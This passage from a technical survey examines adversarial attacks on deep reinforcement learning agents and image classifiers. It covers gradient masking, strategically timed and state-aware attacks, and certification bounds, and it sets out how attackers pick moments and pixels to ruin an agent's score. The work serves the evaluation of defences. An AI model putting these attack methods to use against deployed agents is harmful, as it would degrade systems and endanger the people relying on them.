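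The defence seemed to work very well against the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick a few pixels and turns them fully on or off. The attack's success rate fell to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner found that the original attack followed the gradients of the logits and treated every change in a logit as equally important, a flaw that larger logits magnified. The gradients of the softmax output vanished, so they divided the logits by 100 before the softmax. They also simplified the rule for picking pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to attack.

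*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists several other attacks that also broke the defence. One is the optimization attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses a difference between logits as its loss.

Gradients can also vanish in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained networks to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones, an easy task on which networks become extremely confident. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was exactly 0. The table shows the percentage of images that two of these networks still classified correctly under attack. They have the same architecture, but one was also trained on ambiguous marks.

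| Budget | Ambiguous marks: cross-entropy attack | Ambiguous marks: logit-difference attack | Clear marks only: cross-entropy attack | Clear marks only: logit-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 64/255 | 64.5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 255/255 | 64.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Two of the cross-entropy results suggest that the attack is missing perturbations that would work. In the network trained on ambiguous marks, accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows, although a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Both networks also keep much of their accuracy at 255/255, where the attacker can turn any image into any other.

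The network trained on clear marks was in fact hard to attack at small budgets. Even the logit-difference attack flipped almost no decisions at 16/255. So a vanished gradient invalidates the test, but it doesn't prove that the network is fragile.

### The case of A2PD

A2PD, the distillation method that widens a student's probability margin, needs the same scrutiny. Qu and colleagues tested it with PGD (the multi-step gradient search), FGSM (its one-step version) and JSMA. All three attacks use gradients, and JSMA is the attack that failed against defensive distillation for superficial reasons.

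The PGD attack started from the clean frame and increased the cross-entropy loss. With K steps and a budget of ε, each step could move a pixel by at most ε/K, so a pixel could move by the full ε only if every step moved it in the same direction. If the gradient was zero at one step, later steps couldn't make up the missed movement. Going from 10 steps to 50 made each step smaller but didn't let the search go any further.

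A2PD's training also rewards the two causes of masking, high confidence and small loss gradients. Qu and colleagues present weaker gradient information as an advantage because it makes perturbations harder to generate, but it only stops attackers who rely on this gradient.

The A2PD paper responds to the problem of masking in one sentence, saying that maximizing the gap can alleviate it. It cites *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019), which proves a bound like the CLEVER-Q theorem, in which the guaranteed radius is the gap divided by the steepest slope. Shrinking the slopes therefore doesn't help if the gap shrinks with them, as it does when a high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal. A2PD's wide gaps rule out this kind of masking, so the response is partly right.

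But Finlay and Oberman go on to describe the opposite case. When the temperature approaches 0, the gap approaches its maximum, but the steepest slope grows without limit and the guarantee again shrinks to nothing. Suppose there are two actions, the observation is a single number x, and the lead in Q-values falls steadily from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.1:

| Temperature | Probability margin at x = 0 | Steepest slope | Guaranteed radius | True input margin |
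|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| 0.004 | 1.00 | 625 | 0.0016 | 0.1 |

At the lower temperature, the probability margin stays above 0.99 for the first 96% of the way to the tie, then falls sharply to 0. At the clean observation, the gap is practically 1 and the gradient is practically 0, which is what A2PD's loss is designed to produce, but the action still changes at the same place. The reply therefore doesn't answer the objection, because a wide probability gap can itself cause gradient masking.

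Two results suggest that some of A2PD's robustness is real. Finlay and Oberman trained image classifiers with a similar gradient penalty and tested them with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. At a budget of 8/255, their classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 59%, compared with 99% for an undefended network. In A2PD's own tests, the 50-step attack at 3/255 lowered the Pong score, so the gradient can't have vanished in every state. On Road Runner, however, the average score was higher under every attack than without one. The differences were well within the variation between episodes, and an attack that hardly worked would give the same result. Attacking the same students through their logit differences would resolve much of the doubt.

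### Image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Masking may also have causes other than large margins. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers trained with standard supervised learning with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement version, the image is the state, the label is the action, and a correct label earns a reward of 1. During training, the reinforcement learning network picked a random label half the time to explore. It trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised network.

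They also trained a version of each network on perturbed images, using a method called TRADES that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. These are their main results for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, as percentages of images classified correctly:

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised + perturbed images | Reinforcement + perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
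| No attack | 90.7 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| Perturbations made on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 38.5 |
| AutoAttack, after its first attack | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| AutoAttack, after its last attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, reinforcement learning seems to have made the network far more robust. Zou and colleagues found that the network's gradients were smaller and their directions less stable. Successive attack steps pointed in similar directions in the supervised network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but in the one trained with reinforcement learning the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid one another.

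The transfer test shows that the reinforcement network was still vulnerable. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on one network and uses them on another. The direct attack had left the reinforcement network's accuracy at 55.8%, but perturbations computed on the supervised network, with the same norm and budget, cut it to 8.3%. An attacker with full access to the reinforcement network had therefore missed perturbations that worked on most images.

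Results at different attack budgets suggested the same conclusion. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy only from 71% to 69%, but lowered the supervised network's from 54% to 18%.

Zou and colleagues also prove that the logit margin at the end of an attack is at least the starting margin minus the sensitivity times the distance the search moved from the clean image. A search that keeps reversing direction stays close to where it started, so it can't reduce the margin much. But this bound applies only to the point the search reached, and a flip may lie elsewhere within the budget.

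The paper gives the same budget of 7 for AutoAttack and the ℓ2 attack, but the supervised network kept 15.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's first attack and only 5.0% under PGD, even though the stronger attack should leave less accuracy. The AutoAttack figures closely resemble the ℓ∞ results at 8/255, so AutoAttack probably used a different norm or a smaller effective budget. A better search may therefore not be the only reason the reinforcement network's accuracy dropped from 55.8% to 16.7%.

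AutoAttack's last attack is Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the network repeatedly while changing random squares of the image. Zou and colleagues treat its figures as the results of a separate test. But the figures for AutoAttack's four attacks are probably cumulative, each showing the accuracy that remains after that attack and all earlier ones, because accuracy never rises from one attack to the next and the second and third figures are identical for every network.

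The results for training on perturbed images are better evidence that the decision boundary moved. The model trained this way with reinforcement learning kept 32.4% accuracy after all four attacks, compared with 12.0% for plain reinforcement learning and 19.6% for the supervised version. It also had the highest accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and under transferred perturbations. Part of its apparent robustness was still masking. Perturbations made on the supervised version cut the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy to 22.6%, while a direct ℓ2 attack left it at 48.6%.

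It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the improvement over the supervised version. If the networks trained on perturbed images kept the same schedules, the reinforcement version made 20 times as many passes through its perturbed images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, its lead after all four attacks was only about one percentage point.

### Natural changes to the image

Even a sound attack tests only one set of perturbations. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with changes that need no knowledge of the network, such as compression artefacts and brighter, blurred, slightly rotated or shifted frames. The agents included ordinary ones and ones trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL to resist small changes to each pixel.

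In one test, Korkmaz brightened every pixel by the same amount. Increases of 3.1 to 20, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale, made an agent trained against perturbations lose nearly all its score but hardly affected an ordinary agent. Ordinary agents also did better than agents trained against perturbations across wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

The pattern had exceptions. With a fixed amount of blur on Bank Heist, the SA-DQN agent lost 0.3% of the score it could lose, while the ordinary agent lost 98%. Most other changes at fixed strengths ruined all the agents' scores, so those tests can't rank them.

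These failures are consistent with the agents' training, which covered changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. But they are surprising compared with the ordinary DQN that lost every point in Pong at that budget. How can an agent withstand a uniform shift of 20/255 but not an adversarially chosen change of 1/255?

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Agent A is the earlier Atari agent, with a lead of 0.05 and 28,224 slopes of size 0.001, half of them positive and half negative. Agent B has the same lead, but all its slopes are −0.0001. An attacker who chooses the direction of each pixel's change can erase A's lead with changes of less than half a brightness step, but needs about 4.5 steps to erase B's. If the whole picture becomes brighter by the same amount, the effects in A cancel and its lead doesn't change. In B they add up, and 10 steps of brightness lower its lead by 0.11, enough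 to change the action. B is therefore ten times as robust as A against chosen pixel changes but less robust against brightening, even though both have the same action margin.

Korkmaz measured scores, not margins, and so didn't directly test whether a margin stops predicting flips when the type of perturbation changes. But sensitivity, and so the ratio of gap to sensitivity, depends on which perturbations are allowed. Ranking states by margin may therefore be accurate for small pixel changes but wrong for blur or rotation.

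### What a credible test needs

Attacks in a margin study should follow the gradient of raw score differences, not of the cross-entropy loss. The study should also report how often the gradient was exactly 0 and whether this happened mostly in states with wide margins.

A simple way to check the attack is to multiply the weights and biases of the network's last layer by 100. This leaves the greedy action unchanged for every observation, so the attack should find perturbations of about the same size as before. If it needs larger ones or fails more often, its results depend on the scale of the scores.

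Researchers should also plot the success rate against the budget, up to the full range of pixel values. The rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% at the full range unless the agent always takes the same action. At that budget, an attack can turn the current observation into any recorded observation in which the agent chooses a different action, so a failed attack means the search failed to find a perturbation that exists.

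At least one attack should use no gradients, and another should transfer perturbations from a control policy, such as a student trained without the gap term. Carlini and Wagner also advise researchers to work out why an attack failed and whether a small modification would make it succeed.

The study should also test natural changes to the image, with a separate correlation for each. Some are easier to test than pixel attacks. Brightness, for example, is a single number, so a program can raise or lower it in small steps until the greedy action changes. This search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the result.

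## What attacks timed by the gap reveal

Researchers studying margins attack states to find out whether the agent's actions change, while an attacker who wants to lower the agent's score needs to know which moments are worth attacking. Lin and colleagues attacked states where the relative action preference, the probability of the agent's most preferred action minus that of its least preferred one, was large. Those would be poor states to attack if a large gap protected the action.

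### The strategically timed attack

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame. Lin and colleagues objected that this makes the attacker easier to detect and wastes effort on frames where the action hardly matters. Ideally, an attacker with a limited number of attacks would find the combination of moments and perturbations that lowers the total reward most. But an episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose the moments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, and each attack also changes what the agent sees afterwards.

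They therefore used a shortcut, the strategically timed attack. At each step, the attacker computes the relative action preference. Only if it reaches a threshold β does the attacker perturb the observation to make the agent take its least preferred action. Raising β makes attacks rarer. For a DQN, the attacker computes the preference from the softmax probabilities described earlier.

The reasoning is that a well-trained agent should spread its probability evenly when every action is equally good, so a strong preference suggests that a wrong action would lose reward. In the Pong game described earlier, the preference was below the threshold at step 25, when the perturbation did no harm, and above it at step 84, when the perturbation made the agent lose the point.

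Lin and colleagues tested A3C and DQN agents on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They made the perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack, stopping once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, slightly less than two brightness levels. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps cut the reward as much as attacking all of them.

The reward could fall this far only if the attacker changed actions in states where the policy strongly preferred one action, and only if the choice of action mattered in those states. A large gap can therefore indicate that a wrong action would do a lot of damage, rather than that the state is safe from attack.

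### Stakes and fragility

A state's stakes are the reward that the agent can expect to lose by taking a wrong action there. Its fragility is how small a perturbation can change the action, so a fragile state has a small input margin. The damage from a single attack depends on both. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the set of actions that an attacker can make the agent take in a state without exceeding the budget. If the agent plays normally afterwards, the most that one attack can cost is

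Q(s, a₁) − [lowest Q(s, a) among the actions in that set]

where a₁ is the greedy action and the Q-values are the true ones. Fragility determines which actions are in the set, and stakes determine how much each one costs. If the set contains only a₁, the damage is 0, however high the stakes.

Suppose one state has Q-values of 5 and 1 and an input margin of 3 brightness steps, while a second has Q-values of 5 and 4.9 and an input margin of half a step. An attacker with a budget of 1 step can do no damage in the first state and only 0.1 in the second. With a budget of 4 steps, the attacker can do damage of 4 in the first state, which makes it by far the better target.

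For a DQN, the lead used to compute the guaranteed radius is also the network's estimate of how much return the agent would lose by switching to another action. The radius is therefore larger when the choice of action matters more, unless sensitivity grows as fast. In Pong, sensitivity may well grow faster, because when the ball is close to the paddle, moving it a few pixels can turn the best move into the worst. The radius certified by Wu and colleagues did rise as the ball came back, but the noise added in their smoothed policies limits the sensitivity.

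Margins and stakes can also disagree, because a margin comes from the network's scores and the cost of an error comes from the environment:

| | A wrong action costs a lot | A wrong action costs little |
|---|---|---|
| **Large margin** | The ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. The agent strongly prefers up, and moving down loses the point. | The ball is flying away. Training has left the agent with a strong habit of moving up, but it would have time to correct any move. |
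| **Small margin** | A robot reaches a junction unlike any it met in training. It scores both exits almost equally, but one leads off a ledge. | The ball is far away, and the agent scores up and down almost equally. |

A state in any of the four cells can be easy or hard to flip, because neither the margin nor the severity of an error determines the distance to the nearest point where the action changes.

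### Why the attack does not rank states by fragility

Relative action preference compares the probabilities of the most and least likely actions, so a state can exceed the threshold even when the top two actions are nearly tied. If the preference is c, the probability margin between the top two lies between 2c − 1 and c. A preference of 0.9 therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0.8, but at 0.5 or below the top two actions can be tied. Lin and colleagues plotted their results by the share of steps attacked, not by the threshold, so the plots don't show how wide the margins were.

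The perturbations in these attacks were also chosen to produce the least preferred action. Switching the agent to one particular action takes at least as large a perturbation as switching it to the nearest alternative. A successful attack therefore proves that the input margin is within the budget, but a failed one doesn't prove that the action is stable, because a perturbation within the budget might still have switched the agent to the runner-up.

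The attack budget may also have been too large to reveal differences between states. Ordinary DQNs lose every point in Pong to changes of one brightness step, and this attack allowed almost two. If an attacker can change the agent's action in nearly every state at that budget, states with strong and weak preferences will look equally fragile, even if their input margins differ a lot.

Finally, Lin and colleagues judged success by reward, which would be the same whether an attack at step 25 flipped the action or failed. Their experiment shows that attacks do damage in states where the agent strongly prefers one action, but not whether its action is easier or harder to change in those states than in others.

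### Does the timing matter?

The experiment compared timed attacks with attacks at every step, but not with the same number of attacks at random steps. The missing comparison is important because attacking a random quarter of the steps might also have ruined the score. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), Kos and Song showed in 2017 that perturbing less often can save computation and still be effective.

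Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did include random timing. They attacked DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Timing by relative action preference worked best, but that attack also used better perturbations. It computed them on a surrogate agent trained on the same game, whereas the randomly timed attack used a network trained only to imitate the target's moves.

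The researchers' own timing rule allows a fairer comparison because it used the same imitator as the random attack. One network predicted the next frame for each possible action, and another estimated the reward from that frame. The attacker attacked when these estimates differed widely between actions. This lowered the agents' scores markedly more than random timing did. Inkawhich and colleagues expect timing to help most in paddle games such as Pong, where the critical moments are easy to tell from the rest. The result supports attacking when the stakes are high, but the rule uses predicted rewards rather than the target's own action margin.

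Testing directly whether an agent's preference for an action measures how much is at stake doesn't require an attacker. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of discounted reward if the agent takes random actions for the next n steps and then returns to its policy. The paper estimates this loss by saving the game at that moment, replaying it many times with different random actions, and comparing the rewards with those of the undisturbed game. Because no observations are altered, the agent's fragility to such changes doesn't affect the estimate.

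The replays can stop before the game ends. If changes in reward are spread evenly over time, stopping after h steps misses a share γʰ of the loss. With γ at 0.99, that share falls to 1% after 459 steps.

Grushin and colleagues compared true criticality with relative action preference in Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. They found a clear relationship, but also "significant limitations" in how accurately the preference predicts the loss. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short earlier account of the method, also describes the relationship as often noisy. Some states with a strong preference are therefore harmless, and some with a weak preference are critical. Timed attacks can reveal the harmless states, because attacking them wastes effort, but tend to miss critical states that the rule never selects.

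Even so, Grushin and colleagues converted the measure into a useful "safety margin", the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a set amount of reward reaches 5%. When an A3C agent played Beamrider, 47% of its losses occurred at the lowest 5% of safety margins, over nine times the share expected by chance. A human supervisor who watched only those moments could potentially prevent almost half of the losses. The terms "safety margin" and "action margin" are easy to confuse because a strong action preference, meaning a large action margin, usually goes with a small safety margin.

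### Later ways to choose the moment

Several later rules don't compare actions. The survey describes Kos and Song's method as attacking when the agent's estimate of future reward is above a threshold, and so when there is much to lose. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) does the opposite, attacking when the estimate is low, for example when a running robot is about to fall. Both rules measure how well the agent is doing rather than how much its next action matters, and these can differ because a state can be very good or very bad whatever the agent does next.

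Rules that do compare actions conflict in a similar way. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) points out that some attackers wait until the agent strongly prefers one action, so that they do more damage, while others wait until the Q-values have low variance, so that they stay hidden. Low variance means that all the actions have similar values, so the value gap is small too. A flip there should lose little value, which probably makes it harder to notice. It may also need only a small perturbation, but that depends on the sensitivity, which the variance doesn't measure.

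Attacking only selected frames can also save computation. An attacker who can't see inside the network may have to estimate its gradient by nudging each input up and down and checking the output. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a typical Atari observation. It proposes reducing the number of queries by selecting frames or by estimating the gradient from a sample of pixels.

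Li, Pan and Cambria criticize rules that rely on a hand-set threshold and ignore long-term effects. They train a second agent to decide at each step whether to attack. Part of its reward is the share of attacks that change the victim's action minus the share of steps attacked. If 80% of its attacks change the action and it attacks 20% of the steps, this part is 0.6. The other part grows as the victim's total reward falls. The attacker therefore learns about fragility from the changed actions and about stakes from the lost reward, without needing a margin to estimate either.

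*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two attacks. The Critical Point Attack uses a model of the environment to predict the outcome of each possible attack and picks the most harmful one. It needed to attack as few as one or two steps. The Antagonist Attack trains an agent to choose both the moment and the wrong action. These results suggest that much of what makes a moment worth attacking is what happens afterwards, which the gap between current scores captures only partly.

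*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments no untargeted attack can produce the worst possible result, however well it is timed. An untargeted attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action without choosing the replacement. Suppose an agent at a junction normally moves right, and the attack makes it move down. Timing lets the attacker choose only between right and down, so the attacker can't send the agent up, even if that is the most harmful route.

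Qiaoben and colleagues list the attack by Lin and colleagues as untargeted, although it aimed at the least preferred action. The argument still applies, because that attack also allows only one replacement action in each state. Even if the least preferred action is the worst single mistake, another action may lead to a state where the next attack would do far more harm.

They prove a similar result for untargeted attacks at every step. The path to the worst outcome sometimes includes an action the agent would take anyway, so an attacker who changes every action pushes the agent off that path. To avoid both problems, they first train a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturb the observations so that the agent imitates that policy.

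### Protecting the states that matter most

Defenders can also take into account how much the choice of action matters in each state. Liang and colleagues give each state an importance weight, equal to its highest Q-value minus its lowest. They trained a DQN on Pong and compared many states. The state with the highest weight showed the ball close to the agent's paddle. In the state with the lowest weight, the choice of action made little difference to future reward.

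The importance weight is close to relative action preference, but without the softmax, which can distort how much the choice of action matters. Suppose each of Pong's six actions has a Q-value of either 1 or −1. If five actions have a value of 1, the relative action preference at temperature 1 is 0.17. If only one does, it is 0.52. In both cases, the worst action's Q-value is 2 below the best action's, so the importance weight is 2.

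The training method WocaR-RL penalizes the policy for changing its action distribution under the worst perturbation within the budget, and multiplies the penalty by the state's importance weight. If two states have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty for the same change is nine times as large in the first. A wide spread of Q-values thus marks a state as needing more protection, which would make little sense if a wide spread guaranteed safety.

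Liang and colleagues trained agents without the weight on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These agents earned less reward under attack than agents trained with it, especially against attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Adding the weight to an older defence, SA-PPO, also helped. The actions in these tests are continuous, so a program has to search for the highest and lowest Q-values.

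The full WocaR-RL method also did well on Atari. On Road Runner, it scored 8,239 against a trained attacker with a budget of 3/255, compared with 5,516 for SA-DQN and 1,290 for RADIAL. These scores don't isolate the effect of the weight, because WocaR-RL also trains the policy to choose actions with a better worst-case outcome.

### Perturbations that depend on the state

More recent work adjusts the perturbation itself. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread a perturbation evenly over all its inputs, the robot made small detours but still arrived. When they concentrated the same budget on the inputs covering the area ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Their attack, STAR, learns to put more of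 the perturbation on critical inputs.

STAR doesn't use an action margin to choose its targets, so its results don't test whether one predicts robustness. However, its training objective rewards the attacker for lowering both the victim's reward and the entropy of the victim's action probabilities. This encourages attacks that make the victim more certain while it performs badly, so a confident choice on a received observation may be the result of an attack.

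Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, vary the size of the perturbation during training. An agent can't learn to cross a narrow bridge if an attacker scrambles its observations every time it steps onto it. In open ground, the agent could recover from the same perturbation. They therefore limit the attack in each state so that a share α of the reward at risk remains achievable:

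return under attack ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return)

If the normal return is 10, the worst-case return is 2 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to get a return of at least 6.8. A network estimates the return for different perturbation sizes, and a program finds the largest size that meets this condition. This is nearly the reverse of the strategically timed attack, because perturbations become weaker where they could do the most harm.

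In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained against a single perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Agents trained with α at 0.6 earned more reward than agents trained with random sizes, both with and without an attack.

The gap in this method is the difference between the return with an attacker and the return without one. It already combines stakes with fragility, since the worst-case return depends on what the attacker can make the agent do. Schott and colleagues do not use an action margin to set the perturbation size, or test whether a margin would predict that size.

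## Whether keeping the same actions keeps the reward

If an attacker never changes an action, the agent plays as it would have without the attack and earns the same reward. Once the attacker can change even one action, the agent could lose anywhere from none to all of its reward.

To study that loss, Zhang and colleagues add an attacker to the Markov decision process and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each state s has a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in its place, usually all those within the budget. The attacker picks one, ν(s), and the agent chooses its action based on that observation. In their analysis, the attacker follows a fixed rule, so the same true state always produces the same false observation.

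Finding the most damaging attacker against a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. In Venkatesh and colleagues' formulation, the attacker sees the true state, chooses the false observation as its action, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

Finding the best policy against such attackers is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states and two actions. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Action 2 is right in state 1, and action 1 is right in states 2 and 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any state in place of any other. The table gives the total discounted reward from each starting state:

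| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action everywhere, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right action everywhere, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice, with or without attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1, with or without attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The attacker ruins the policy that is best without an attack by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The other two policies don't depend on the observed state, so the attacker can't affect them. Only "always action 1" secures 100 from states 2 and 3, but it does worse than random choice from state 1, so no policy is best from every state.

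In this example the value gap is only 1 in every state. The right action is worth 100, and the wrong one is worth 99, because it earns nothing now but leaves the agent free to play well afterwards. The attacker still takes all 100, by causing a mistake at every step. For an optimal policy, the loss is exactly

lost value = expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ × [Q(sₜ, best action) − Q(sₜ, action taken)]

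where the states are the ones the agent visits under attack and the Q-values are the true ones. Here the sum is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. The damage therefore depends on how often the attacker can change the action as well as on the value gap at each change.

### A bound that is too large to use

Zhang and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at any true state and at any observation the attacker may show there. The value lost to the strongest attacker is then at most α × D, where

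α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and α is 19,802. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200.

For a DQN, D is 0 if no action can change in any state, and the bound then correctly gives a loss of 0. Otherwise D is 1, even if the action can change in only one state and the agent never visits it. The bound is then 19,802, which is 99 times the largest possible loss. For a policy that samples its actions, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01.

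The bound does justify training a policy to keep its action probabilities stable, as Zhang and colleagues do. It guarantees that perfectly stable actions protect the reward, but it gives almost no guarantee when actions are only mostly stable. Zhang and colleagues consider a "certified reward" impossible for most tasks because the environment is too complex to trace the effects of every possible change. Later papers have tried to guarantee the reward directly, including Wu and colleagues' paper on smoothed policies and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

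### Estimating the worst-case reward

The action certification rate, the share of visited states with a certified action, measures only how stable the actions are. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the RADIAL paper, proposes two measures that also take reward into account.

The absolute worst-case reward comes from an exhaustive search. At each step, a program uses bounds on the scores to list every action an attacker might be able to give the highest score. It then tries all of them, continues from each resulting state, and reports the lowest total it finds. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, the true worst case can't be lower than this total. But the search can take prohibitively long. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, there are about 10²⁴ paths.

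The greedy worst-case reward follows just one path. At each step, the program

1. computes each action's score at the true observation, along with a lower and an upper bound on that score within the budget;
2. keeps every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound;
3. takes the action with the lowest score among those it kept, collects the reward and moves on.

Suppose three actions have scores of 2.0 (bounds 1.4 to 2.6), 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) and 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7). Only the first two have upper bounds above the highest lower bound, 1.4, so the program keeps those two and takes the second.

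The greedy figure can be lower than the true worst case if loose bounds let the program take actions that no real perturbation could cause, and higher if the lowest-scoring action isn't the most harmful one. The second error may be common in robustly trained agents if, as Korkmaz argues, their training distorts the values of lower-ranked actions. In a small test, the developers checked whether an agent would score its first point in Freeway within 80 steps. At three budgets, the greedy and exhaustive measures agreed in every episode. At two others, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too optimistic in the other three. The certification rate tracked the exhaustive measure less closely.

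### Certification and reward compared

The RADIAL paper reports all these measures for the same agents. "Search attack" in this table means the 10-step gradient search:

| Game | Agent | Certified, 1/255 | No attack | Search attack, 1/255 | Greedy worst case, 1/255 | Search attack, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 75.5% | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
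| Pong | Ordinary A3C | 0% | 21 | 21 | −21 | −17.85 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 3,350 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 23,820 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-A3C | 92.3% | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 31,545 |

SA-DQN's collapse on Pong doesn't contradict its certificates, because they cover changes of up to 1/255 and the attack that caused the collapse was five times as large. A certification rate applies to one budget and doesn't show how quickly protection fades beyond it.

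The RADIAL-A3C agent had no certificate for a quarter of its decisions on Pong, yet its greedy worst-case score was 21. Loose bounds can't explain this, because the program actually took the lowest-scoring action the bounds allowed, and those changes of action didn't reduce the reward on the path it followed.

On Road Runner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under attack, but its greedy worst case was 0. Loose bounds may have made the worst case too low. The score under attack is probably too high, because the search attack is untargeted and so isn't designed to make the agent choose a harmful action. The RADIAL paper notes that this attack sometimes raises an agent's score. Attackers trained to reduce reward do far more damage. At 3/255, SA-DQN scored 20,170 and RADIAL scored 39,560 under the search attack, but both scored far lower against the trained attacker in tests by Liang and colleagues.

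Loose bounds can also hide real stability. Zhang and colleagues' search-trained version of SA-DQN had a certification rate of 0% on Pong but still scored 21 under attack. For the version trained with bounds, published certification rates on Road Runner at 1/255 are 47.5%, 60.2% and 81.9%, while the scores under attack all lie between 44,300 and 44,960. Different bounding methods or different copies of the network could explain the spread, but either way, the training method alone doesn't determine the rate.

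An agent can also have a disastrous weakness despite a high rate. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions and has certificates for 999 of them. If the remaining decision comes at the start and can send the robot off a ledge, a rate of 99.9% doesn't guarantee any of its reward. As Schott and colleagues point out, perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory, unlike those in image classification. One changed action can lead the agent into states where it has no certificates, and a rate measured on its usual trajectory doesn't include those states.

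Finally, an agent's actions may be stable but poor. A Freeway agent trained with an alternative version of RADIAL's loss reached a certification rate of 100% and scored 21.75 at every budget, probably by moving up regardless of what it saw. The agent trained with the standard version had a certification rate of 99.8% and scored about 33.

### When either action is good

Changing an action does no harm when the original and new actions are equally good, and a small value gap can indicate that they are. If the attacker can only force actions whose true value is within g of the best one, the formula for lost value gives a total loss of at most g/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and g of 0.01, the loss is at most 1, even if the attacker changes every action in the episode and the certification rate is 0%.

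This argument holds only for the gap between the actions' true values. A small gap between the network's estimates does not give the same protection, as with the robot that scores a safe exit and a ledge almost equally.

### The consistency assumption

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that near-ties are almost the only obstacle to a policy that is both optimal and robust. They assume that every observation the attacker may show has the same optimal action as the true state (the consistency assumption), as with the slightly altered Pong frames described earlier.

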